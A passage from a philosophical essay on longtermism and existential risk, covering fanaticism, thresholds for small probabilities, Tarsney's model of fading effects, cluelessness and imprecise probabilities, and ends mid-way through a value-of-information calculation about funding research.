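Fanaticism has its own problems with consistency. In the St Petersburg gamble, there is a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite, and someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble to saving any finite number of people. Suppose that person is given two separate tickets for the gamble. However many lives the second ticket turns out to save, they would rather have the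 undrawn first ticket, even though the two were equally good before either was drawn. Beckstead and Thomas construct similar gambles for every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected value.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) weakens Wilkinson's appeal to consistency. It examines his argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas. One relies on the principle that if you would make the same judgement whatever you learned, you should make it now, and the other on the principle that things you can't affect shouldn't change how you rank your options. Russell finds that both principles, in their general form, are inconsistent with fanaticism. Restricted versions do support it, but Russell concludes that all the remaining consistent views are very strange.

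Infinite prizes raise a further problem. If a small chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future civilisation that is almost sure infinite value is impossible. It could build an excellent finite utopia, but if it were fanatical it would probably devote nearly all its resources to looking for infinite value, as long as it wasn't completely certain of failure. Preventing extinction might still be a priority for fanatics today, since a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to find infinite value if it exists. But their main reason for preventing it would be that remote possibility, rather than the much more likely future lives of finite value.

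The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a more practical objection. A gambler who repeats a bet often enough will probably get close to its average result, but people live only once and don't have time to repeat very unlikely bets that often. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices, so the bets do repeat. This reply is reasonable for a one-in-a-million chance but not for 10^-20. If eight billion people each made one independent bet at those odds every year for a billion years, there would be a 92% chance that none of them ever won. Bets on human survival aren't independent either, because every donor is betting on the same event.

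Even someone who rejects fanaticism may find it hard to avoid. One popular way to handle moral uncertainty is to treat it like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility across the theories one finds plausible. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under this method, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes a person's choices reckless, because a weighted sum with one unlimited part is unlimited. They suggest this may be a reason to reject the method. One alternative is to follow whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true.

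### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest alternative is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton defends a modern version. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal would have refused the mugger's offer and kept his wallet.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues for such a rule on the grounds that people have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision, so a practical rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson answers that the new threshold would need a margin of error too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore everything. Smith also seems to prefer a version in which the threshold drops below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite. This version deals with the St Petersburg gamble, but people who followed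 it would still have to pay the mugger.

What a fixed threshold excludes also depends on how finely people describe the possible outcomes. Ten more years of happy life could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so someone following the rule could end up ignoring all ten years. Beckstead and Thomas fix this with "tail discounting", which ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. It still gives odd results near the threshold, where a slightly higher chance of creating one life can be better than a slightly lower chance of creating 10^80. It also still favours some long shots. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good.

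The implications of such rules for existential risk depend on which probabilities people ignore. Suppose ten million donors together could fund a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, so each contributes a chance of 10^-10. If donors ignore small chances of *making a difference*, none of them will give, even if they all think the project is worth funding. Tail discounting instead discounts the improbable best and worst outcomes, whatever caused them. If humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving with or without a donation, neither survival nor extinction is improbable enough to ignore, so even a tiny change in the odds counts almost in full.

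Discounting small probabilities excludes very large futures that are too unlikely. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, people would have to ignore Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System, but not their 0.01% chance that it fills the Milky Way. This fits Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, which, according to a summary, defends longtermism even on the assumption that people should discount small probabilities.

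### Limits on value and aversion to risk

Another approach keeps expected value but caps how much value there can be. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which considers such a cap as a defence of maxipok, notes that it also solves the St Petersburg problem. Suppose all future lives together can never be worth more than a trillion present lives. Cutting existential risk by 10^-20 is then worth at most a hundred-millionth of a present life, so Bostrom's most extreme claim fails.

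Ordinary work on existential risk can still be worthwhile if value has a ceiling. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $100 on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 10^-12. With a ceiling of a trillion lives, that is worth about one life, or 40 times as much as spending $100 on bednets. Bednets would do more good only if the ceiling were below about 25 billion lives. The comparison may even overstate the value of bednets, because if humanity survives and value gets close to the ceiling, saving one more person adds almost nothing.

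This is also the main reason to doubt the ceiling. If enough happy people already live in distant galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas add the case of a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was equally good. If the historians are right, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds very little. A theory meant to avoid long shots could therefore recommend instead helping a few people in a way that works only if an unlikely conspiracy has hidden a terrible past.

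The effect of risk aversion depends on how a theory represents it. In ordinary expected utility theory, a risk-averse person gives less weight to each additional life. Suppose the score for saving N lives is log10(1 + N). Saving a billion lives then scores 9 and saving 10^52 lives scores 52, so a 10^-20 chance of saving the larger number is almost worthless. But a 1% chance of saving 10^52 lives scores only 0.52, less than the 0.6 for saving three people with certainty. Very few people are so cautious, and even this much caution doesn't avoid fanaticism in principle, because the logarithm has no upper limit.

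The philosopher Lara Buchak instead adjusts the probabilities, giving more weight to the worst outcomes. If a risk-averse person squares the probability of gaining 10^16 lives, raising that probability from zero to 10^-8 is worth one life rather than 100 million. But if humanity already has an 80% chance of surviving to gain those lives, raising that chance by 10^-8 raises its square by about 1.6 × 10^-8, which is worth 160 million lives. This kind of caution can therefore strengthen the case for preventing extinction, the outcome a cautious person most wants to avoid.

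### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In *Exceeding Expectations*, an unpublished paper that Wilkinson discusses, Christian Tarsney starts from a much weaker rule called stochastic dominance. Under this rule, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some level. The rule alone doesn't rank saving one life for certain against a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number, because the first option is more likely to save at least one person but the second is more likely to save at least two.

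The result can change when the total includes everything else in the universe. Nobody knows how much value exists elsewhere, and the uncertainty could easily cover billions of lives. Saving one person lifts the total past a particular level only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life. If the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution (a curve with a single peak and very thick tails) with a scale of a billion lives, the chance of this is at most about one in three billion. The gamble has a one in two billion chance of lifting the total past a level in the middle of the distribution. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also does better at every other level, so stochastic dominance favours it.

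Wilkinson reports that this works for Cauchy distributions whose scale is at least the certain gain divided by the gamble's probability. Tarsney thinks people's uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for probabilities of one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. So someone who rejects expected value may still have to prefer a 10^-8 chance of preventing extinction to saving one life. For a 10^-20 chance to be preferable to saving a billion lives, the scale would need to be at least 10^29 lives.

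The rule restores much of expected-value reasoning without assuming that people should maximise expected value, but it may restore too much. If the mugger's happy days counted as moral value, a scale of 10^16 days would be enough for the rule to favour paying him. That is only about 3,400 years of life for each person alive today.

The choice also depends on uncertainty about things that seem irrelevant, such as life in the ancient Indus Valley, which is Wilkinson's example. A person might prefer the gamble now but know that they would stop preferring it if archaeologists discovered what life there was like, whatever they found. Wilkinson treats this as an argument for fanaticism, since a fanatic would prefer the gamble before and after the discovery. But a fanatic with two St Petersburg tickets has a similar problem, so the argument doesn't clearly favour either side.

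### Whether the probabilities here are tiny

Many people who work on existential risk reply that their probabilities are nothing like the mugger's. They are right about some of these probabilities, but the ones used in the argument vary widely.

| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe happens in about a century (Ord) | 1 in 6 |
| Humanity goes extinct by 2100 (superforecasters) | 1 in 100 |
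| A large American programme prevents a global catastrophe within a decade (Shulman and Thornley) | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion spent on AI safety prevents a catastrophe (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 |
| One of 1,000 researchers sharing that money equally makes the difference | 1 in 100 million |
| A $100 donation makes the difference | 1 in a trillion |

Governments routinely act on chances of 1 in 1,000, so a society that pays for such a programme isn't being fanatical. An individual researcher or donor has much worse odds. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* replies that supporting this work is like voting, which few people consider a mugging although one vote almost never decides an election. The comparison is fair in that many small contributions can add up to a large effect. But the chance of a tied election can be estimated from thousands of past elections,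 while the effect of a $100 donation can't be estimated this way because there are no past extinctions to use as data.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, uses the same comparison with voting to argue that people usually misdescribe the choice. A voter's candidate already has a substantial chance of winning, and humanity already has a substantial chance of surviving. One person's vote or donation raises that chance very slightly. Tarsney thinks people should care about how things turn out, not about whether they personally made the difference. But he also thinks that anyone who dislikes giving up a certain good for a tiny probability should equally dislike giving it up for a tiny *change* in a middling probability. So the comparison describes the donor's situation correctly but doesn't remove the worry about giving up a certain good.

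Tarsney proves that a rule against ever giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one conflicts with three modest principles: preferences shouldn't run in circles, a clearly better gamble should win, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Ceilings on value and tail discounting satisfy these principles, so neither can rule out every such trade. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality neither requires nor forbids it. On that view, a donor may reasonably choose either AI safety or bednets. But the theory then no longer determines which is better, and strong longtermists want to say more than that either choice is reasonable.

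Estimates of how many people the future will hold often include a further small probability. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^18 future people can come entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System. A $100 donation justified by this figure has a 10^-12 × 10^-9 = 10^-21 chance of securing the future that gives it most of its value, only about five times the chance that the devil's last ticket works. Even the full $1 billion has a chance of only 10^-14. This problem doesn't arise for someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth and thinks a future of 10^14 lives is quite likely. For them, a programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction saves about 100 billion lives in expectation, without relying on any probability that a government would normally ignore.

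## Whether effects on the far future can be predicted

A donor who accepts expected value and is willing to act on small probabilities still needs some idea of what a donation will do. Critics doubt that anyone has such an idea about the far future, for three reasons. The effects of an action may fade, because later events undo them or would have produced the same result anyway. The effects may last for millions of years, but in a direction nobody can foresee. Or people may lack the concepts even to list what could happen, as someone in 1800 could not have listed engineered viruses as a danger.

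Answering one of these objections may not help with the others. Showing that effects last would remove the worry that they fade, but it would make the worry about foresight more serious, because the effects of a mistake would last too.

### How fast effects fade

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how effects fade over time by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries, which he expects to produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other tries to reduce existential risk, and succeeds if an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now that would not otherwise have existed.

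That difference lasts until the first "nullifying event", after which the world is in the same state whether or not anyone spent the money. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or settlers from elsewhere might have replaced it.

If these events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). The far-future value of the project is then

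p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt.

The integral starts a thousand years from now and ends when the universe, or the Earth if nobody leaves it, can no longer support life. In the formula, n(t) is the number of stars people have settled by time t. Tarsney fills in the other quantities as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| p, the rise in the chance of surviving a thousand years | 2 × 10^-14 | All human work over that time could raise it by at least 1%, and $1 million buys two trillionths of the work |
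| v_e, value on Earth | 6 billion years of healthy life per year | Roughly today's level |
| v_s, value around each settled star | 300 million years of healthy life per year | Ordinary people living on planets |
| Speed of settlement | A tenth of light speed | Known physics seems to allow more |
| Last date that counts | 100 trillion years with space settlement, 500 million without | The stars burn out, or the Sun makes the Earth too hot |

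Most of these choices are deliberately unfavourable to longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million would lower the risk by 10^-8, 500,000 times Tarsney's p. The next table gives his results as multiples of the value of the health programmes.

| Rate of nullifying events | Average wait for one | Value with space settlement | Value if people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
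| 10^-2 a year | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10^-3 | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10^-6 | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10^-8 | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, the existential risk project is better if the rate is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Tarsney finds a rate that low plausible but not obvious. If people stay on Earth, the rate has to be below 1.2 × 10^-8 a year, or one event every 83 million years. He considers that extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might evolve more often than that.

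Space makes such a difference because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time while settlers spread through the galaxy. During that phase, halving the rate of nullifying events multiplies the project's value by about 16, compared with 2 on Earth.

The result for Earth also depends heavily on p. If p is 10^-8, the Earth-bound project is better whenever the rate is below 0.006 a year, or about 45% a century. This assumes that a reduction in risk now would raise the chance of lasting the first thousand years by the same amount. So someone who expects that people will never settle space can still believe that the effects last long enough, if they are fairly optimistic about what money can do today.

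Uncertainty about the rate strengthens the longtermist case. Tarsney thinks people should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement and, if it happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate of one in a million or less. These two small credences are enough to make the project worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of that value depends on a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability, and the $1 million has only a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making the difference within that scenario. Tarsney also considers a more extravagant future with very fast spacecraft and computers around every star. An anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested that parts of this scenario might deserve a probability as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, and I. J. Good's generation would have been badly wrong to be that sure about much of today's technology. Still,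 the disagreement shows how little the evidence constrains these numbers.

Preventing extinction scores well in this model because extinction is both important and hard to reverse. Someone who buries a piece of metal that won't corrode can be fairly sure of changing the world for a million years, but only trivially. A new constitution is important, but later people can repeal it, or might have adopted it anyway. Tarsney therefore expects nullifying events to be more frequent for reforms of institutions and values than for work on preventing extinction.

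He also worries that civilisation might last while its quality fluctuates between good and bad, so that its survival has an expected value close to zero. He answers that the good and bad would have to balance almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that the average is zero, but not to someone who says that nobody knows whether it is positive or negative.

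### What forecasts and history show

Tarsney thinks the main obstacle is lack of knowledge rather than lack of power. An ordinary person who knew the chances of every consequence could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Real forecasters know far less. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within about five years, though Tarsney points out that it stayed above chance. A 2013 study of technology forecasts concluded that the long-term ones did worse than random guesses.

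All this evidence concerns fairly short periods. In a 2019 survey of the research, Luke Muehlhauser counted any forecast over ten years as long-range, and many of the forecasts he found were too vague to score. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead.

Some predictions about the distant future can be reliable even if political forecasts are poor. Someone can know that a person who dies today won't vote in a 2050 election without knowing who will win it. Similarly, it is easy to predict that humanity will build nothing in the year 5000 if it is extinct by then. Predicting whether a surviving humanity will build something good is much harder, more like predicting who will win the election.

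Economists have looked for very old events that still affect the present. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) reported that German towns where people murdered Jews during the Black Death were also more violently antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011) found that members of the groups slave traders had raided most heavily are less trusting today.

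Morgan Kelly criticised the statistics behind this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so 300 towns aren't 300 independent pieces of evidence, and a method that treats them as independent can make a coincidental correlation look almost impossible to get by chance. Kelly replaced the historical variables in a set of well-known studies with randomly generated geographical patterns, which often fitted the modern data better. Some of the claimed effects may still be real. But nobody in 1349 foresaw the politics of the 1920s, so even a real effect is evidence only that effects can last, not that people can predict them.

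### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea what the total consequences of their actions will be, and that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who helps an old woman across a road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive. The consequences of helping her then include everything those children and their descendants do.

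Greaves argues that such effects do not shrink over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If 10,000 later effects are each as large as the help itself, and each is equally likely to be good or bad, their total, whether good or bad, will on average be about 80 times as large as the help. So nobody can know whether helping the woman will in fact make history better.

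Greaves thinks this is harmless, because people have to choose by expected consequences. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but refusing to help her might do so just as easily. Since there is no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel exactly in expectation, leaving only the foreseeable benefit to the woman. She calls this simple cluelessness.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, by which people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no evidence to favour any of them. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that its cover has a single colour. The chance of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves thinks the principle is much less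 troublesome than Lenman supposes, and it seems safe in the case of the old woman, because each bad result that could follow from helping has a counterpart that could follow from not helping.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to prevent malaria. Saving children may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. These effects could easily be larger than the benefit to the children. The donor can't appeal to symmetry, because the reasons on one side don't match those on the other.

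*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. The distinction does need some repair. Friederich (2025) points out in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that helping the old woman makes some unforeseen events more likely, such as the helper falling in love with her son. He suggests that a case is simple if there is no reason to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be better overall than those of the other, even if the probabilities are not exactly equal.

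Friederich also explains the difference by how much a cause depends on other conditions. Some causes work only if countless other conditions are just right, as when a delay on the pavement leads to a particular conception, while others, such as pressing a light switch, work in a wide range of conditions. Unforeseen effects of the first kind usually give no reason to prefer one act over the other. Effects on population size are closer to the second kind, because a large enough health programme will probably change population size whatever else happens, so a donor can't dismiss them as noise.

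### An act that raises one risk and lowers another

Mogensen argued in 2021 that complex cluelessness may leave a donor unable to rank the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. His argument uses imprecise probabilities. When the evidence is poor, a person may have no good reason to pick 2% over 5%, and a range then represents their opinion more honestly than a single number. On this approach, one act is better than another only if it has at least as much expected value on every probability in the range, and more on some.

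Suppose a laboratory wants money to study dangerous viruses. Its research would help people prepare vaccines, but it might also help someone build a weapon.

| Effect of funding the laboratory | Change in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Better vaccines | Falls by 1 to 4 in a million |
| Leaks and weapons | Rises by 1 to 3 in a million |
| Both together | Anything from a rise of 2 to a fall of 3 in a million |

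With 10^14 future lives at stake, funding the laboratory could result in the loss of 200 million lives in expectation or save 300 million, depending on which reasonable probabilities are used. These estimates therefore don't establish whether funding it is better than not funding it.

This does not mean that the two options are equally good. If they were, any small advantage would make one of them better. But if the laboratory would also cure 1,000 people of an ordinary disease, the range would shift by only 1,000 lives and would still include both gains and losses. Under the usual rule for such cases, a person may choose either option, because neither is worse.

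Someone who insists on precise probabilities could take the middle of each range and find a net gain of 50 million lives, but they would have to explain why the middle is right, and a small change in either estimate could turn the gain into a loss. Thorstad and Mogensen have objected that rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities permit too much. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) reply in *Bracketing Cluelessness* that a poor rule for choosing does not justify pretending to have more precise beliefs than the evidence supports.

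Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision would defeat their case. They say, for example, that no reasonable range would include a probability that implies AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this far too confident. The size of the stakes can't settle the dispute because, as in the virus laboratory example, making the stakes a thousand times larger would multiply both the possible gain and the possible loss by a thousand.

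### Possibilities nobody has listed

These calculations all start from a list of things that might happen. Tarsney notes that the existential risks people worry about most today were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago. People today can be fairly sure that their own lists are incomplete too, which philosophers call conscious unawareness.

A common way to represent unforeseen effects is to add one more item, "something I haven't thought of", to the list. It is hard to say how likely this item is and how good or bad it would be. Kollin and colleagues report that some philosophers of science see no principled way to choose its probability, and that others would give it no probability at all. Kollin and colleagues think the item calls for a wide range. Suppose every listed effect of a project counts in its favour, and together they lower extinction risk by one in a million. If the unlisted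 effects could change the risk by up to five in a million in either direction, the project no longer has a clear advantage over doing nothing.

A longtermist could answer that unlisted effects resemble the unforeseen effects of helping the old woman. If we know nothing about them, we have no reason to expect more harm than good, and they cancel. This seems right for effects we know nothing about, but we know something about how new fields develop. Research sometimes prevents disasters and sometimes gives people new ways to cause them, and drawing attention to a danger has helped both defenders and attackers. These reasons on both sides make the case complex again.

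### Whether the horizon should be shorter

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, claims that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available will have a noticeable positive influence a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that every act has some chance, however small, of leading to infinitely many good and infinitely many bad results. Adding a finite benefit to these infinite values makes no difference to the total.

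However, buying bednets carries the same chance, so the argument shows that people have to stop counting effects at some date, but not which one. A limit of a billion years would exclude fairly little of the value that longtermists count. In Tarsney's model, if nullifying events happen once in 100,000 years on average, 99% of the project's value arrives within about a million years. A population of a billion on Earth for a million years would still amount to 10^13 lives.

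Schwitzgebel's practical disagreement with longtermists is also smaller than it sounds. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to one of his blog posts, quotes him as accepting much of Ord's practical advice. He objects only to justifying that advice by what people expect to happen a million years from now.

Thorstad's more moderate view, that far-future effects seldom determine what is best outside philanthropy, probably fits most everyday choices. A city council's choice of bus routes will affect who is born and therefore everything that follows, but the council has no reason to think one route is better than another for the year 5000. It can reasonably choose the route that suits its passengers.

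### Setting aside what nobody can judge

When nobody can compare the long-run effects of two acts, an appealing response is to ignore those effects and decide by the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this "bracketing" and try to turn it into an exact rule. Their example is a simplified version of Mogensen's choice of charity. A donation to prevent malaria gives one child a benefit of 10 units, and a donation to grant a wish gives another child 1 unit. Future people gain 50 units if the world's resources last and lose 100 if those resources run out. The chance that resources run out is 30% after the wish donation, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after the malaria donation. The expected value is therefore 6 for the wish donation and between −60 and 15 for the malaria donation, so neither is better overall. If the donor sets future people aside, the malaria donation is better, by 10 units to 1.

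The simplest version of the rule ignores each person for whom the donor can't tell which act is better, and this can give a terrible result. Suppose nobody has any idea how likely it is to rain tomorrow.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A, if it rains | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Act A, if it stays dry | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Act B, if it rains | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Act B, if it stays dry | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

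Act B produces more good whatever the weather. But nobody can say which act is better for Ben or for Cat, so the simple rule excludes them both and recommends A because A is better for Ann. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups for which the acts can be compared. Here that group is all three people, and the rule correctly recommends B.

This version also has problems. It can rank options in a circle, as the asymmetry about creating people does, so Kollin and colleagues add a rule for planning ahead that stops anyone from paying to end up worse off. The result can also depend on how a donor groups future people. If the donor treats everyone born after today as a single group and can't judge the effect on that group, this version ignores all of them. If the donor groups them by century, it may still count the next hundred years. The choice of grouping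 seems too arbitrary to decide where a billion dollars should go.

It is also unclear why people should ignore an effect merely because they can't judge it. The effect on future people is not zero, and it may be far larger than the effect on the child. Kollin and colleagues defend bracketing mainly because it gives sensible answers where ordinary consequentialism gives none. That is an advantage for a donor who has to choose, but it isn't evidence that the chosen act will do more good.

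### Whether preventing extinction escapes the problem

A longtermist can argue that extinction is a special case because it is permanent and clearly bad, and because some ways to prevent it are good on any reasonable view. But a donor still has to know whether a particular project makes extinction less likely. Friederich argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and warnings about a catastrophic risk could give ideas to people who want to cause a catastrophe.

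These examples don't count equally against every project. An asteroid survey is close to Friederich's light switch, because finding an asteroid early gives people time to respond in almost any political conditions. The technology for deflecting asteroids is less safe, since someone could misuse it. There are also few obvious ways a stockpile of protective equipment could make a pandemic worse. Research on AI or dangerous viruses could backfire in many more ways, and people who know these fields well disagree about which work helps.

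The other judgement is that survival is good. Schwitzgebel denies that anyone can justifiably think nuclear war or human extinction is more likely to have bad consequences than good ones over a billion years. Suppose there are only two possible futures, one as bad as the other is good. If someone puts the chance of the good one anywhere from 40% to 70%, survival is worth between −20% and +40% of the good future's value, so even a project certain to prevent extinction has no clear long-run advantage. If the range is 51% to 70%, survival is better on every probability in it. A longtermist therefore has to rule out all the pessimistic probabilities, not just think them less likely. MacAskill's point that people often do good for its own sake, but rarely do harm for its own sake, is a reason to lean towards optimism, but it doesn't seem enough to show that a 49% chance of a good future is an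 unreasonable estimate.

The effects of preventing extinction are easier to predict than those of most other attempts to improve the far future, because there is less doubt that they will last and, for a few projects, less doubt about their direction. But anyone who takes imprecise probabilities seriously and is unsure whether the future will be good still faces some cluelessness about the value of preventing extinction.

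Even if we bracket effects on the far future, effects on people alive now still count. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes, but a reader of *Bracketing cluelessness*, an online post about their proposal, objects that many longtermists expect AI to kill people soon, including people who receive bednets. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, compared with $4,000 each for bednets. Saving a life through AI safety therefore costs only about three times as much, and someone who thinks the work is four times as effective as these figures imply should prefer it to bednets.

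This comparison assumes that AI safety work helps present people on balance. If a donor can't tell whether it does, then under the rule they ignore that effect too, which leaves only the bednets. The asteroid survey clearly helps present people, but for $71 million it saved fewer than three of their lives in expectation by preventing extinction, though it would save more people in impacts that humanity survived.

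## Existential risk as a subject for research

A good reason to reduce existential risk isn't automatically a good reason to research it. Research helps only if it leads someone to act differently, and the improvement has to be worth more than the research cost. A government that has already decided to stockpile protective equipment gains nothing from another paper on why extinction would be bad. When nobody can say whether a project would make extinction more or less likely, it seems natural to study the question before paying for the project. Research can also do harm. For example, a virus laboratory's results might help someone build a weapon.

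### Bostrom's reasons for more research

Bostrom argued in 2013 that existential risk had received far too little academic attention. His best-known evidence is an August 2012 search of Scopus, a database of academic papers. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, it found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a later count from Google Scholar, covering work since 2018. Dung beetles had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449, or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" included. The two searches used different databases and periods, so the much smaller gap in the later count may not be a real trend.

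Both counts depend heavily on vocabulary. An epidemiologist who studies pandemics rarely writes "human extinction", and Bostrom himself notes that a great deal of academic work bears on particular risks. Work that covered these risks together or examined what would follow them was rare. A low count alone also doesn't justify more papers, since a subject may have few because there is little anyone can find out about it.

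Bostrom's economic argument is better. Safety from extinction is a public good, since nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Countries tend to spend too little on such goods because each gets only part of the benefit of its spending. A world government could correct this for clean air, but it would still spend too little on preventing extinction, because most of the people who benefit haven't been born. Research on extinction risk tends to be underfunded for an additional reason, which is that anyone can use published results without having paid for them.

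Nobody can investigate human extinction and do better next time, as engineers do with aircraft crashes. People have to foresee the danger and take adequate precautions at the first attempt, and Bostrom doubts that many institutions can do this consistently. People can still learn something from nuclear near misses and from pandemics that kill millions, though a danger from a new technology may come without such warning.

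Bostrom thinks ordinary scientific methods are poorly suited to studying the largest risks. Researchers can't run trials on a technology that doesn't exist yet, whereas astronomers can count asteroids. He therefore warned that new money might go mostly to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, or to disasters with little chance of ending humanity. That would leave too little for research on superintelligent machines, future biotechnology and permanent totalitarian rule.

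Something like this happened at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. The warning was sound, but the largest risks aren't necessarily the best ones to study. If researchers have no method for making progress on a risk, money for research on it is wasted, however important the risk is.

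### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in the effective altruism movement often compare problems with a test that takes this into account. They estimate the good that an extra dollar does as the product of three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar).

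The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition, and any mistake must be in the estimates. The table compares two invented problems, a risk on which the world spends $100 million a year and a disease on which it spends $10 billion.

| | A neglected risk | A well-funded disease |
|---|---|---|
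| Expected lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected lives saved by an extra $1 million | 2,000 | 250 |

Spending the money on the risk does eight times as much good as spending it on the disease, although the disease is 25 times as tractable. If spending on the risk later rose to $1 billion a year and the other figures stayed the same, an extra $1 million for the risk would save only 200 lives, and it would be better to spend the money on the disease. A judgement that a field is neglected can therefore go out of date quickly.

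Bostrom's count of papers is evidence only about neglectedness. Tractability is usually the hardest ratio to estimate, and it can change as a field grows. The first researchers may make the easy discoveries, or they may achieve little until there are enough of them to train others and check one another's work.

### When another study is worth its cost

A funder also has to decide how much to study a project before paying for it. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the funder has the study's results first.

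Suppose a foundation has $100 million. It can buy bednets, which would save 25,000 lives at $4,000 per life, or fund a safety project that has a 20% chance of working. The project saves an expected 100,000 lives if it works and none otherwise, so it saves 20,000 lives on average. Without research, the foundation should therefore buy bednets. For simplicity, assume that spending less on either one saves proportionally fewer lives.

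A study of the safety project would cost $10 million and give the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the project works. The chance of a favourable result is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Half of the favourable results would be correct, so after one of them $100 million for the project would save an expected 50,000 lives, and the foundation should fund it. After an unfavourable result, the chance that the project works falls to about 6%, and the foundation should buy bednets. On average it would save

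0.32 × 50,000 + 0.68 × 25,000 = 33,000 lives

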